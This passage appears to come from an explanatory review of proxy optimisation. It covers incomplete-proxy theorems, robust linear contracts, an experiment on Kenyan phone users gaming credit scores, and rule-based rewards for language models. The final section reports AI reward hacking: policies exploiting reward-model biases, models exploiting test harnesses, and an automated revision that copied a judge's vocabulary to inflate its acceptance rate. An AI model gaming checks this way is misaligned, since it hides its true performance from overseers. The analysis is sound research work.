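Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none can fall below zero. (These starting values are not from the paper.) If the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, utility changes as follows.

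| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete proxy helps at first, because the designers would gladly trade some diversity for more revenue. Past the middle of the range, further optimisation does harm, and the final result is worse than no optimisation. The curve has the same shape as the gold reward curve in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though nothing here is noisy or learned.

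Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Utility can then become arbitrarily low, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm optimises it. This requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and that pushing the world far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

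The second condition holds if three things are true:

- Utility and resource use are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes.
- The extra utility from an attribute, divided by the extra resources it takes, never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero.
- An extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

Leaving terms out of a reward can be harmless when there are no diminishing returns. If a unit of resources always produces twice as much utility when spent on revenue as on diversity, a system that wastes nothing can maximise revenue alone and utility will keep rising. Real goals are rarely like this, since people do not usually want unlimited amounts of one thing at the expense of everything else.

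The paper also proves that three remedies work, under the further assumption that utility and resource use are smooth and curve in the usual directions. The simplest is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. This is safe but can be very restrictive. In the example, all the resources are already in use, so the system could not improve anything. This remedy also requires the system to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed.

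Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. If the system may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. If it sacrifices omitted attributes only to increase listed ones, the person can make each step an improvement by listing the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources and revising the list before the system has moved far. In the example, the system would optimise revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop.

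The strongest guarantee comes from updating the proxy regularly while the system holds unlisted attributes fixed. Before each small step, the person lists only the attributes that give the most and the least utility per unit of resources at that point. This process converges to the best possible state. Each new proxy is no more complete than the last, but the person replaces it before its omissions can do much damage.

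### When a simple payment is the safest

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes an economic theorem, proved by Carroll in 2015, that favours simple incentives. A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent according to output. The principal knows some of the agent's options, each with a cost and a distribution of output, but the agent may also have others. The principal wants the contract with the highest guaranteed profit, whatever those other options are. Carroll showed that paying the agent a fixed share of output achieves this.

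The theorem assumes that:

- both sides care only about average gains;
- payments are never negative;
- the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour;
- at least one known option produces more than it costs.

A small example shows why a share of output is hard to exploit. Suppose the only known option costs the agent 10 in effort and produces an output of 50 or 150 with equal probability. One contract pays 25% of output, and another pays a bonus of 50 if output reaches 150. Both pay 25 on average, so the agent nets 15 after the cost of effort and the principal keeps 75.

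Suppose the agent can also take a gamble that requires no effort and has a 31% chance of producing 150, but otherwise produces nothing. Under the bonus contract, the gamble is worth 15.5 to the agent, so the agent takes it and the principal's average profit falls to 31. Under the share contract, it is worth only 11.6, so the agent keeps working and the principal still gets 75.

No other hidden option can leave the principal much worse off under the share. The agent will switch only if the option is worth at least 15 to them, and effort never costs less than zero, so a quarter of the option's average output must be at least 15. Average output is then at least 60, of which the principal keeps at least 45. By the same reasoning, the bonus guarantees the principal only 30. The best share in this example is about 32%, which guarantees 46.8.

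According to *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024), the linear contract is the best only among contracts without randomness. Choosing the share at random can guarantee more, and the advantage can be arbitrarily large. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives a variant in which the principal knows every option's cost and average output but not how the output varies, and a linear contract is again the safest. However, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that the linear contract's worst-case shortfall from the optimal contract grows in proportion to the number of actions.

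Carroll's theorem does not contradict the results on incomplete proxies, because its principal cares only about output, so a simple contract that pays for output leaves out nothing of value. The share also works for much the same reason as an equivalent proxy in the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, because more output on average always means more pay. The bonus breaks that link, as the pass mark does. If the employer paid a share of sales but also cared about customers' trust, the contract would be just as simple, and the agent could profit by misleading customers.

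Some of this also applies to rules that score people by their behaviour. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that for any non-linear decision rule, some linear rule has at least as good a guarantee when people respond strategically. But finding the best linear rule is computationally intractable in general, and a linear rule with badly chosen terms can still be easy to game.

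### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use phone data to decide who gets a small loan, and some borrowers have learned to make their data look better. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether a scoring rule can be designed to account for this manipulation. They built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Nairobi used their phones, and paid them according to what a rule predicted about them. One offer was up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the user had a high income.

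The researchers fitted the standard rule with LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so drops many features. They used data from weeks when people had no reason to change their behaviour. For the other rule, they first paid people for one behaviour at a time to measure how easy each was to change. They then chose the weights that would predict best after people had responded to them.

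Their model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. A person then changes it by

weight in the rule / cost of changing that behaviour

The LASSO rule for income deducted 0.395 US cents for each text sent. Given the estimated cost of 0.035, a typical person should respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, which should reduce texts by about 3. Both rules also paid for outgoing calls, which are harder to change. The LASSO rule paid 0.625 cents a call, which should add only about 1.3 calls.

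If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, adjusting the rule's constant term would correct for it. Gaming does damage because some people change their behaviour more than others. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found behaviour twice as easy to change as someone at the 10th. A score therefore measures skill at gaming as well as income.

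The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error of the payments in dollars, for all the predicted traits together.

| Situation | LASSO rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from weeks without incentives | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| People knew the trait but not the rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| People saw the full rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly worse than the LASSO rule on the original data but 11% better when people could see how the rules worked. Publishing the LASSO rule increased its error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule would have increased error by only 9% relative to the secret LASSO rule. When both rules were secret, the difference between them was small and not statistically significant.

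For income alone, the public robust rule had an error of $3.48 and the LASSO rule $3.68, but the difference could be due to chance because the sample was too small. Phone use was also a weak predictor, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and stronger predictors might behave differently.

In the experiment, the researchers limited both rules to three features, so the robust rule's advantage came from which features it used and how it weighted them, not from using fewer. In a simulation with two features, one predicted better but was easy to manipulate, and LASSO wrongly dropped the other first as the penalty increased. A penalty on a learned reward model can favour answer length for the same reason.

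Simple features were often the easiest to game. Participants could change the number of texts they sent much more easily than the day-to-day variation in that number. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, removing every easily manipulated feature sometimes made predictions worse because it discarded useful information. Giving those features less weight kept some of that information.

### Automatic checks for language models

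Developers of language models face a similar choice when they can check answers automatically. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes rules that compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution and check computer programs against test cases. The company used such rules wherever it could because it considered them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". It used a learned reward model for creative writing and other tasks without a definite answer.

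DeepSeek relied on rules more heavily for its reasoning models. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero only on rewards for accuracy and the required format, avoiding neural reward models to prevent reward hacking during large-scale training. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives some support for this decision. When the company used a reward model for helpfulness, it saw a policy exploit the model's biases, which could worsen performance on complex reasoning tasks.

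The rules also left out readability. They rewarded accuracy and the required format, and R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. Readability resembles the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, though it may simply have gone unrewarded rather than competed with accuracy. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek first trained on readable examples and on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards. In a later stage, it changed the proxy by adding learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, while keeping the rules for reasoning.

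A check is harder to game when it covers more of the task. Comparing a final number with the known solution covers almost the whole task if only the number matters, but much less if the reasoning matters too, since a wrong argument can produce the right number. Test cases usually check only some of a program's requirements, so a program can pass them without meeting the rest. Lambert's reports of models that exploit test harnesses fit this pattern. Adding another check does not always help, since the most detailed rule in Yao and colleagues' multimodal experiments did worse than a simpler one.

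*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that compressing a complicated goal into one number does not by itself make a score hackable. For example, a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly. A small flaw close to the model's usual behaviour may also be more dangerous than a large one that the optimiser never finds.

Wahi describes a system in commercial use in which an automated process revised a model's instructions and a second model judged the results. After one revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job. The judge's score alone would have looked like a large improvement, and the problem was found by measuring defect identification separately.
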